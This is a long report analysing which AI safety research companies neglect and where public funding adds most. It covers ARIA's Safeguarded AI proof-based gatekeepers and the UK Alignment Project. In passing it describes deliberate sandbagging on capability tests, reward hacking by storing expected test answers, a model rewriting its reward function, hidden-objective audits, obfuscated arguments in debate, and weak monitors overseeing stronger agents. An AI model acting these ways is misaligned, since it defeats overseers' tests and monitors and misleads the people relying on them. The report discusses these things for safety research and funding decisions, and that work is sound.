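The list of neglected topics depends on how a few papers were sorted. The 1 per cent for misaligned example models represents a single paper, so sorting one other paper differently could have doubled the share. There was at least one borderline case, an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function. Delaney and colleagues discuss it under power-seeking but say it overlaps with work on misaligned example models.

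The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is partly a result of the search method. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate. The search excluded work like this if the title lacked certain keywords or the first author worked elsewhere. In an online discussion of the results, one researcher estimated that the search had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period.

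Unpublished research is a bigger problem. A company may withhold a method because it also makes its models more capable, or a defence because attackers could study it. Robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished for the second reason, so companies probably do more of it than a count of ten papers would indicate. Even a complete list of papers would be a poor measure of effort, because one paper may take a researcher a month and another a large team a year.

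A lack of papers is only weak evidence that a company isn't doing the research, but it means outsiders can't easily build on whatever the company has done. A funder may have good reason to pay for a public version of work that companies already do in private, though it should not count all of that work as additional.

### Harms after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers research on systems already in use, which Delaney and colleagues left out. Strauss's team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025. Using keywords and an OpenAI model, the team identified 1,178 papers about safety or reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

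They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and with harms after release, such as "clinician", "misinformation", "persuasion" and "hallucinations". They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of the four authors was credited with half a paper. By this count, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4 per cent) matched, compared with 217 of 3,578 university papers (6 per cent).

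The 4 per cent is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, not just their safety research, and some of the 67 papers may not be about safety at all. For instance, Strauss and colleagues classed only 18 per cent of the papers that mentioned finance as safety research. The 4 per cent could also be too low, because a keyword search misses papers that describe the same problems in other words. When Strauss and colleagues had two AI models examine the papers on testing and evaluation, the models classified 15 to 35 per cent as dealing substantially with problems after release.

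The differences between subjects are more informative. Companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, and universities published 28. On misinformation, companies published 8 and universities 53. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so accuracy made up about twice as large a share of companies' papers as of universities', and misinformation about a third as large a share. We would expect this from the usefulness incentive, because invented facts annoy a company's customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people.

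Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of deployed systems on commercial pressure and a preoccupation with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). But commercial pressure on companies can't be the whole explanation, because universities don't sell chatbots and still reached only 6 per cent. University researchers also lack the data to study deployed systems.

### Access to data on deployed systems

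Without companies' records of real use, outsiders have to work from databases of known incidents, tests of public models, and a few old or heavily summarised collections of conversations. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, Clio covered only users of Anthropic's own app, not businesses that build products on its models.

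Companies have legal as well as commercial reasons to keep these records private, because any evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation in them could help someone sue. The public evidence appears to be getting worse. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that reports of AI incidents are increasing, while transparency about the large models behind many AI products fell in 2025 after improving the year before.

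Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of data access for high-risk uses. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records by law. Companies that shared data and researchers who studied it would get some protection from lawsuits. American banks already work under a similar arrangement, in which they must report suspicious transactions but nobody can sue them for a report made in good faith.

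A grant can't buy access to a company's data if the company refuses to give it. Once a company agrees, public money can pay for a secure place to analyse the data, staff to remove personal details, and researchers who don't need the company's approval to publish. Without access, a large grant for research on harms after release would probably pay mostly for further study of old conversations that researchers have already examined.

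### Whether universities have filled the gaps

A newer count suggests that academic conferences have not made up for what companies leave out. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used AI models to sort 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers over that period. Of the 2,182 safety papers in total, 761 were about interpretability, 37 about agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them), 19 about multi-agent safety and 3 about misaligned example models.

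Less than 1 per cent of the safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, and even fewer drew on audits. Both shares were nearly 5 per cent for papers on AI ethics. Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with racism, and found that 8 of the safety papers mentioned race. They deliberately defined safety narrowly and counted most research on discrimination as ethics, so their definitions explain some of the difference between the two fields. Ethics researchers already have more experience of studying AI in use, so a programme on harms after release could recruit from their field and take few people away from safety.

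Conference papers are an incomplete record of safety research. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, and that the newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts. The count of three papers on misaligned example models is therefore almost certainly too low.

### Misaligned example models since 2024

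Companies have done more of this research than the 2024 forecast suggested. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a secret goal and had four teams try to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights or training data. That year, OpenAI researchers trained models on wrong advice in narrow subjects and studied the harmful behaviour that appeared in other subjects.

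Delaney and colleagues had partly allowed for this, noting that Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach and might continue it despite the incentives. Their analysis is more useful for predicting what a typical company will do than what Anthropic will do. A funder that relied on the 2024 list could have paid for experiments that Anthropic was about to publish.

Companies' interest in this work may not last, however. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable future systems under human control. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda for the company. Public money could at least keep some of this expertise outside the companies, so that one management decision would not end the work.

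### Agents in teams

Multi-agent safety has also attracted company support. Two studies from autumn 2026 came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers. Their lead authors were at Harvard University or worked independently, and each study had at least one author at Anthropic.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that behave well alone also behave well in a team. In one task, AI agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445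 a patient.

Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than programs written by an agent working alone. With Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap was about 35 points. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

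Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent does its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. That may be an overestimate, because the AI model used to identify these behaviours in the transcripts had been given the number of cases each program missed. The link was also weaker in the news task. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and give the whole team a written safety specification.

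*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people. In one test, 4 to 16 agents shared a limited computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single agent serving everyone. In a simulated clinic, each agent tried to get an urgent patient into a full calendar. Among cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team failed to book the appointment by the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end 80 per cent of the time.

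Agents also had to place joint food orders and book trips. They often completed the order before an important message reached them. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 succeeded in 73 per cent of the cases it had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent when they reran the cases without this change.

Faults like these would annoy paying customers, which may help explain Anthropic's support. Delaney and colleagues thought usefulness was the one incentive that would draw companies to the topic. A grant for research on how one company's agents work together might therefore replace money the company would have spent.

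Delaney and colleagues worried most about accidents between different companies' systems. If a Claude agent and a competitor's agent make a disastrous deal, for example, each developer can still blame the other. Such accidents remain largely unstudied. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. Paliskara and colleagues also tested models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, but reported results for one model at a time.

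Outsiders can study such cases through ordinary paid access, but this is expensive. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 scenarios. Running all of them once in every arrangement takes about 5.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that companies charge for. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times, which would cost about $108,000 for one model at an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens. They write that most researchers can't yet afford such experiments, but a public grant could easily cover the cost.

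### Safety by design and long-horizon theory

The best-known backers of safety by design are outside the frontier companies. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the main public backer. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own.

Theory has lost some support as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading centre for agent foundations, moved away from the subject because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Funders should take this decision seriously because it came from a nonprofit, whereas companies neglect some research because they can't profit from it.

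AI may make theoretical research cheaper. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Companies could run similar systems on the mathematics of safety, and outside researchers could pay to use them. As with formal verification, people would still have to decide what was worth proving.

### Comparison across developers

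Few companies will pay for a fair comparison with their competitors when they can't be sure of doing well, but charities have paid for some. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic got the highest overall grade and OpenAI came first in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the French company Mistral came last.

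Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public policies, research and the companies' own disclosures. A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing more, even if its models don't become safer. The institute's chair has accused AI companies of "sprinting toward a cliff", so a company with a poor grade can question the institute's neutrality, and it might find a public body's grade harder to dismiss.

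Comparable test results would be better evidence, but Stanford HAI found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI tests. Outsiders can run the same tests on every public model, but they need the companies' cooperation to examine a model's internal workings or to test it before release, as government testers do.

### Candidate gaps for public funding

Where a company gains little from the result and outsiders can do the work, public money is most likely to fund research that would not otherwise happen. On those grounds, comparisons across developers and research on how different companies' agents interact look like stronger candidates for public funding than the 2024 list suggests, and misaligned example models look like weaker ones. Research on harms after release needs access to data at least as much as money.

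| Gap | Does a company gain from the result? | Can outsiders do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon theory | Very little for years, though possibly a great deal if it succeeds | Yes, usually without access to private models |
| Multi-agent safety, one company's agents | Yes, because customers notice when agents work together badly | Yes, but large experiments are expensive |
| Multi-agent safety, different companies' agents | Little, because each company can blame the others | Yes, through paid access, but companies would have to make most of the fixes |
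| Deliberately misaligned example models | Little commercially, but Anthropic and OpenAI have done it anyway | Yes, on models with released weights, though results may not hold for the newest private ones |
| Harms after release | Yes for errors that customers notice; other findings may lead to lawsuits | Only in part, unless companies share data on real use |
| Comparison across developers | Only if it expects to do well | Yes for public models, but deeper tests need the companies' cooperation |

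## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million British programme that began in 2024 and set out to build AI systems whose safety a machine could check by mathematical proof. This is a kind of safety by design, a topic on which the frontier companies had published almost nothing. ARIA, which is modelled on DARPA, plans to end the programme in late 2027.

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that an ARIA programme should pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". Safeguarded AI is a good test of this additionality rule because companies' models learned to write proofs while the programme was under way.

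### The gatekeeper

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for one job, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. ARIA wanted numerical guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

Engineers would first write a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid or trial behaves, including what they are unsure about. They would then write a safety specification, which states what must not happen in that model, or how unlikely it has to be. Before an AI system could act, it would need a proof certificate showing that its actions met the specification, which a small, trusted program would check.

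This design avoids having to define what makes a chatbot harmless. An AI system that only runs a power grid needs a definition of a blackout, which engineers can write. The design also lets an untrustworthy AI write the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid one.

In ARIA's plan, mathematicians and programmers would build the languages and tools, a machine-learning team would train AI to use them, and industrial teams would try out the results. An early outline, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, reserved £18 million of machine-learning funding for a non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice to applicants, put the budget for the software tools and interfaces at £14.2 million.

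### A proof for a power grid

An invented and very simplified example shows what a certificate might contain. Suppose an AI system manages the spare generating capacity that grid operators keep in case a power station fails. In the world model, each minute the grid either loses one unit of spare capacity, with probability 1/11, or gains one, with probability 10/11, and the reserve has no upper limit. The specification requires that the chance of ever running out be no more than one in a million.

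Testers would need millions of simulated runs to see even a few failures that rare. A certificate can settle the matter with a danger score:

danger score = (1/10)^(units of spare capacity)

The score is 0.001 with three spare units, 0.1 with one, and 1 when the reserve is gone. The checker has to confirm that the score never rises on average from one minute to the next. With three units, the average score a minute later is

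(1/11 × 0.01) + (10/11 × 0.0001) = 0.001

which is exactly the same as before, and the sum works out equally well for any other number of units.

A gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow, and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a one in a million chance of ever holding £1 million. In the same way, a danger score that starts at one millionth has at most a one in a million chance of ever reaching 1. Six spare units give that starting score, so the AI system may run the grid with six units in reserve, but not with five.

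Mathematicians call a quantity like this a supermartingale. One of ARIA's theory projects, at the University of Birmingham, studies certificates based on supermartingales. A real grid has too many lines and generators, and faces too many kinds of weather, for anyone to write the score by hand. Ammann's thesis proposes training a neural network to act as the score. Finding a suitable network may take a lot of computing, but checking it should take much less.

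The proof would still depend on the world model being right, so Ammann also describes a monitor and a backup controller. If the reserve began falling by two units a minute, which is impossible under the model, the monitor could detect this and hand the grid over to the simpler backup. The specification can also compare the AI system with doing nothing. This would suit a grid that already has occasional blackouts, because the AI system would only have to keep any added risk very small.

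### Two cancelled rounds

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the £18 million machine-learning round. It had already offered up to five teams funding to spend three and a half months preparing their proposals. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple now thought that many of the abilities the round was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default", and that ARIA would probably have selected no team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed.

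Dalrymple was in effect predicting that most of the £18 million would pay for something companies were about to do anyway. Public funders seldom act on such a prediction so late in a competition. The prediction was also reasonable. In a 2025 test that ARIA later cited, ordinary commercial and open models had to write programs, with proofs, to meet 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and on 27 per cent of those in Lean, a more general proof language. Vilkinsons, whose start-up HASH works on the programme, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that specially trained models were no longer considered necessary for using the mathematical tools.

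But the money would also have paid for a capable machine-learning team outside the companies, with governance that ARIA had approved. Company models can do that team's technical work, but they don't offer the same independence, because a company can raise its prices or withdraw a model and rarely lets outsiders examine the weights. Dalrymple's explanation covers only technical ability. If independence was the more valuable part of the grant, ARIA gave up more than it saved.

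In 2026, ARIA made its second cancellation, dropping the next round of industrial applications. According to the programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, these projects were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chatbot. The plan relied on the possibility that developers would not openly release the riskiest models, but ARIA concluded that this had turned out to be false. It let the first-phase projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few.

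ARIA justified the second cancellation by arguing that the industrial systems would now do less good, not that companies would build them. The first cancellation removed work with low additionality, but the second may have removed work that nobody else will do. ARIA's rule would not have required the second cancellation, and a funder that looked only at additionality might have kept the wrong round.

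### The move to proof tools and cybersecurity

Dalrymple became an adviser in the spring of 2026, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. ARIA (2026) presented the change as part of its model, in which programmes should continue after their founders step down. In a thesis published in May, Ammann moved the £18 million into open-source proof tools.

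Existing proof software suits a person working on one file at a time. Ammann wants a shared database that lets many AI agents work on parts of the same proof at once and accepts a theorem only if its proof is valid. Other teams are designing ways for people to inspect the specifications and assumptions, since a correct proof would not reveal errors in them.

The thesis also shifted the applications work towards cybersecurity, where AI has made attacks cheaper. ARIA offered £20 million in May 2026 and has since put £22 million into eight projects. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, once led DARPA's programme on verified drone software, and the new projects follow a similar plan.

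ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out an eight-week cycle. Each team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving its main security properties. An independent Red Team, which can watch all of this work, then attacks the software for a week. In the last week, the builders study the results and agree a new target with ARIA.

One suggested target is SSH, the software that administrators use to log in to remote servers. A single bug in an SSH server can give attackers control of millions of machines. A team would start by proving that the server handles incoming data correctly and never lets anyone skip a login step, then try to extend the proof to a complete server that could replace existing ones.

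The teams must publish all their specifications and proofs, but they keep ownership of the software. If they take no steps to sell or deploy it within a year of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require an open release. These terms deal with the spillover problem fairly well, because other developers can learn from the proofs even if the software is private.

ARIA expected a typical team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. About seven cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so computing could take £1.4 million of a grant of £2.5 million to £3.5 million. Some of that computing money will presumably pay frontier companies for the use of their models. Eight teams of that size would employ only 16 to 32 people, mostly specialists in security and formal verification, so the projects should draw few people from other AI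 safety work.

### Company models that write proofs

On 10 November 2026, ten weeks after ARIA's cybersecurity projects were due to start, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that AI agents at Google DeepMind had verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The agents wrote more than three million lines of proof in Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the total as about 6.5 million. Even the lower figure is more than six times the length of the seL4 proof, though a longer proof is not necessarily harder.

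The proof applies to the machine instructions that the computer runs, so it does not depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) reports that DeepMind released the files openly.

Dalrymple's forecast about proof-writing therefore looks right, and it came true quickly enough to threaten the new plan too. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggested verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol to showcase ARIA's tools. Cryptographic libraries and protocols also come first in Ammann's list of possible applications. A company has now done much of one such project at its own expense and given away the result. If ARIA paid a team to verify another famous piece of cryptography, much of the grant might replace work that companies would have funded themselves.

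EconoTimes reports that DeepMind's proof covers a test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole software library that Signal uses. A company needs only one impressive example to show what its agents can do, so it has less reason to verify the remaining code or to repair the proof each time Signal's programmers change something. It has even less reason to verify the remote-access software at a waterworks, where the equipment may be decades old and the operator cannot shut it down for an upgrade. In its call, ARIA gives particular weight to components that can protect such systems without a complete redesign, and these pass the agency's rule much more easily than cryptography does.

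The Android project looks weaker on this test. Google develops Android, owns DeepMind, and would suffer if attackers took over millions of phones. Public funding could still add something if the project covers code that Google has no plans to verify, but ARIA should be able to explain why Google would not pay. The work on containing AI agents is harder to judge. Frontier companies need secure containers for their own agents, but a hospital or regulator may want one whose proof it can have checked independently of the developer.

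The proof checker itself is a stronger candidate for public funding. If a checker has a bug, an AI system searching through millions of possible proofs may find it and "prove" something false. Everyone who uses the checker would benefit from a more reliable one, but no single user has much reason to pay for it. ARIA names this as a priority in its call.

Public funding may add most by supporting the writing of specifications. DeepMind's researchers chose the properties that its agents proved, and someone has to choose the properties to prove for every other system. Most of the people who know what a water company's software must never do are employed by water companies, and few of them can write formal logic. ARIA is funding software that would help them write specifications, and it plans to introduce its cybersecurity teams to infrastructure operators.

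Public money might speed up work that a company would eventually do anyway. If ARIA's teams verified an SSH server in 2027 that a company would otherwise have verified in 2029, the verified server would be available two years earlier. Those two years could be valuable while AI-assisted attacks are increasing, but they would be worth much less if nobody installed the server until 2029.

The eight-week cycle lets ARIA drop a target at little cost once a company has started on it. However, the call's nine measures of a project's success include the realism of the threats considered and the chance of adoption, but not whether somebody else would have done the work. ARIA could add that question to each review, and check at the end of 2027 which of the rejected applicants' targets had been verified without its help.

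### What the specification leaves out

A proof protects only against what the specification and the world model cover. In the grid example, the model allows for the loss of one unit a minute. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance of a storm that knocks out all six units at once. The certificate would still be mathematically correct, but the true risk would be at least a hundred times the promised limit. The monitor might detect the storm too late to help.

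ARIA accepts this objection. In its call, it warns that specifications may be incomplete, attackers may use routes nobody considered, and assumptions about the rest of the computer may be wrong. Its main answer is the Red Team, which can look for those gaps while the builders concentrate on the proof. Verifying lower layers of the system also helps, because each verified layer removes an assumption, but neither measure can show that no gaps remain.

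ARIA does not intend the proofs to cover attacks that trick an employee, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with a supplier's products or measure a device's physical emissions. It cites estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime, and values a robust defence against them at £1 trillion a year or more. That figure is for the whole problem, and a few dozen people working for just over a year will solve only a small part of it. ARIA is more persuasive on a smaller scale, when it argues that a defender who no longer has to worry about bugs in the firewall has more time to deal with fraudulent emails.

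A complete specification can still be bad. If it forbids only a general blackout, the AI system may cut off the same village every evening to protect the rest of the grid. Choosing which risks are acceptable, and for whom, is a political decision. ARIA has funded six teams of economists, lawyers, philosophers and others to work on questions like this. Companies have probably competed least with this part of the programme, since they have little reason to pay for public deliberation about the rules their products must follow.

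### Safety without an agreement on gatekeepers

The original programme aimed to influence governments as well as engineers. Successful demonstrations would help persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement on this is less likely. Without an agreement, a gatekeeper protects only the organisations that choose to use it, and someone planning an attack will choose a model that has no gatekeeper.

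In reply, Ammann proposes making society harder to damage. A verified firewall works against any attacker, regardless of which model they use or what that model's developer has agreed to. Each installation is useful on its own, whereas a rule that all powerful AI must use gatekeepers does little until most developers obey it.

The programme now deals with a smaller part of AI safety, because secure software does not affect an AI system's goals or the advice it gives. Cybersecurity also has paying customers and many other funders, while research on gatekeepers has few of either. ARIA's earlier work was clearly additional but might never be used. Its new work is more useful and may well reduce more risk per pound, but it is closer to what others already fund, so it is more important to check whether each project would have been funded anyway.

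If governments later wanted to require gatekeepers, they would need evidence that the idea works outside a laboratory, and the cancelled industrial round might have supplied some. A small public grant to keep one demonstration going, perhaps on part of a real grid, would keep open the option of requiring gatekeepers at a fraction of the original cost.

### Free tools and more capable models

ARIA's tools may also help companies make their models more capable. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple presented this as an advantage. Frontier companies want difficult new tasks to train their models on, and ARIA would release its tools and examples for them to use.

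A proof checker is valuable in training because it is hard to cheat. Companies often train a model to program by rewarding it when its code passes tests. The model may learn to pass them without solving the problem, for instance by storing the expected answers. That doesn't work with a proof, which has to hold for every possible input. The model can still exploit a weak specification or a bug in the checker, but it has fewer ways to cheat. A company could therefore run more of this training with less human supervision, and the resulting skill might carry over to other programming and reasoning.

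Dalrymple called the arrangement a win-win, because models that are better at proofs would make ARIA's tools more useful. But a public safety programme would then pay for part of the companies' training material. If a company responded by spending more of its own money on formal reasoning, that spending would appear in the statistics as crowding in, even if the company mainly wanted a better coding product.

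The effect is probably small, because companies have already trained models to write formal proofs without ARIA's tools. Ammann's own reading list includes work from 2025 in which DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with existing checkers. However, this also weakens Dalrymple's case for the benefits. If companies can train good proof-writers without ARIA's tools, the tools will not do much to improve the next generation of models.

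ARIA could limit the risk by keeping its worked examples private, but outsiders trust a verified system partly because they can inspect its specification and proof. Approved reviewers could inspect them in confidence, though this would exclude most of the engineers who might build on the work. Publication seems better for security software, since companies can now generate millions of lines of proof themselves. The argument for secrecy would be stronger if ARIA's teams discovered a training method the companies lacked.

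### Results so far

The programme has produced more plans and mathematics than working safeguards. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, mostly at universities, to define common languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of them as closed and at least eleven as active. The projects are meant to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. Ammann hopes it will do for uncertain knowledge what the relational model of 1970 did for databases. This is a very ambitious goal for a document that needs to find users before the funding runs out.

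Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, wrote a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a system will settle down after a disturbance. Such methods could let engineers certify each region of a grid separately, on stated assumptions about its neighbours, and then join the proofs. Companies had little reason to pay for such abstract work, and many of the mathematicians came from outside AI safety, so public funding probably added a lot here, though ordinary university grants might have supported some of the work.

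The first industrial projects have mainly reported preparatory work. Vilkinsons's team at HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and chose the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. The team is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. The University of Oxford (2025) announced another project to calculate guarantees for AI that manages business processes. Neither ARIA nor Oxford describes a gatekeeper in everyday use.

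ARIA has not yet reported findings from the eight cybersecurity projects on the programme's page. If they started on schedule, their first cycle ended in late October 2026. ARIA has kept the competition open. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October as the latest deadline and warned that ARIA might fund nobody in a given round.

The Red Team's reports will be the best early evidence, but they may be hard to interpret. DARPA's attackers had six weeks with each vehicle and had already broken into the unverified versions. ARIA's attackers have one week per cycle, though they can study the software as the builders write it and use AI to help. If they fail to break into a verified SSH server, the proof may have worked, or a week may have been too short. ARIA could tell which by also giving them a week to attack an ordinary SSH server.

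## The UK Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a grant fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that also tests companies' models, launched it in July 2025. The fund has supported theorists in fields such as economics and computational complexity, whose work AI companies seldom commission.

### From £15 million to £27 million

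The fund opened with just over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of free cloud computing from Amazon Web Services and, for start-ups, venture capital from private investors. Its first backers included Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and ARIA.

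Even £15 million (about $20 million) was a lot for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several charities and investors joined the project, bringing its total funding to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* does not give the other backers' shares, so it is unclear how much of the fund is public money.

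### The first round

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7 per cent of all applications. The winners were in eight countries, and their fields included mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects.

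Geoffrey Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, wrote in November that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. The new backers brought in £12 million, nearly enough to close the gap, yet 41 shortlisted applicants still got nothing. Some may have failed the later expert review, so not all 41 were necessarily good projects that lacked only money.

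### Rules for an agent that hides its abilities

One grant went to economists who study mechanism design, the design of rules that lead people to act well on information only they have. For example, an auctioneer who does not know what each bidder would pay can choose rules that make bidders reveal it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this idea to an AI agent whose goals and capabilities are unknown to its user.

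One problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An agent can appear less capable than it is, but not more. Whether testing helps depends on which agents have worse goals, the more capable or the less capable ones.

An invented example shows why. A firm lets AI agents order supplies, and only the agent knows the right amount to spend on an order, which is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. Some agents would overspend by £10 every time and others by £30, but the firm can set a spending cap. As in the economists' own examples, doubling an error quadruples the damage.

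The best cap for agents that overspend by £10 is £90. They reach it whenever the right amount is above £80, and in those cases the right amount averages £90. By the same reasoning, the best cap for agents that overspend by £30 is £70.

Suppose the capable agents are the ones that overspend by £10. The firm can give a £90 cap to every agent that passes a difficult test and a £70 cap to the rest. Capable agents try their best on the test to get the higher cap, and weak agents can't pass it. The firm does as well as it would if it knew each agent's preferences.

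If the capable agents are instead the ones that overspend by £30, the firm wants to give them the lower cap. But they can fail the test on purpose to get the £90 cap meant for weak agents. Bergemann and colleagues show that the test is useless in such cases, so the designer can do no better than one rule for everyone. With equal numbers of each kind of agent, the best single cap is about £78.

AI companies already use test results to decide how freely to release a model. The analysis suggests that this practice is most dangerous when more capable models also have worse goals, which is the situation alignment researchers fear. A company would be slow to pay for this research because it doesn't lead to a product, any competitor can use it, and it casts doubt on the company's own safety tests. But Koh also lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so at least one company has some interest in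 such work.

The paper has a more hopeful result for cases where a weak AI monitor chooses the rewards for a stronger agent. The designer can limit the monitor to a carefully built set of reward schemes, so that even a biased monitor does best by picking one that makes the stronger agent do what people want. The result assumes that the agents have stable preferences and respond to rewards as the theory predicts. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised and hope that experiments will follow.

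### Checking an answer without redoing the work

Complexity theorists study how much work it takes to solve a problem and to check the answer. People who supervise AI systems need to know this, because they may have to judge answers they could not have found themselves.

The best-known proposal is debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, in theory, a judge who follows simple rules can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if the debate runs for enough rounds. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including many that seem to take an impractically long time to solve.

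That guarantee depends on debaters who can always find the winning argument. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described an experiment in which Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. Dishonest debaters learned to give long, complicated arguments containing a mistake nobody could find, and the honest debater could only insist that a mistake existed. Irving said researchers still have no good solution to this problem, called obfuscated arguments.

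*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which the Alignment Project supported, uses interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a single AI system instead of judging between two. The proofs are "doubly efficient", meaning that an honest system needs only a realistic amount of computing to answer and the checker needs far less.

A standard example from computer science shows that checking an answer can take far less computation than producing it. An AI system produces an answer for the product of two tables of numbers, each with 10,000 rows and columns, which takes about a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method. The checker makes a random list of 10,000 zeros and ones. It multiplies the list by the two original tables in turn, then separately by the system's answer, and compares the results. This takes about 300 million steps.

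If the claimed answer is wrong, the results still match at most half the time. After 20 rounds with new lists, the chance of missing the error is

(1/2)^20 ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

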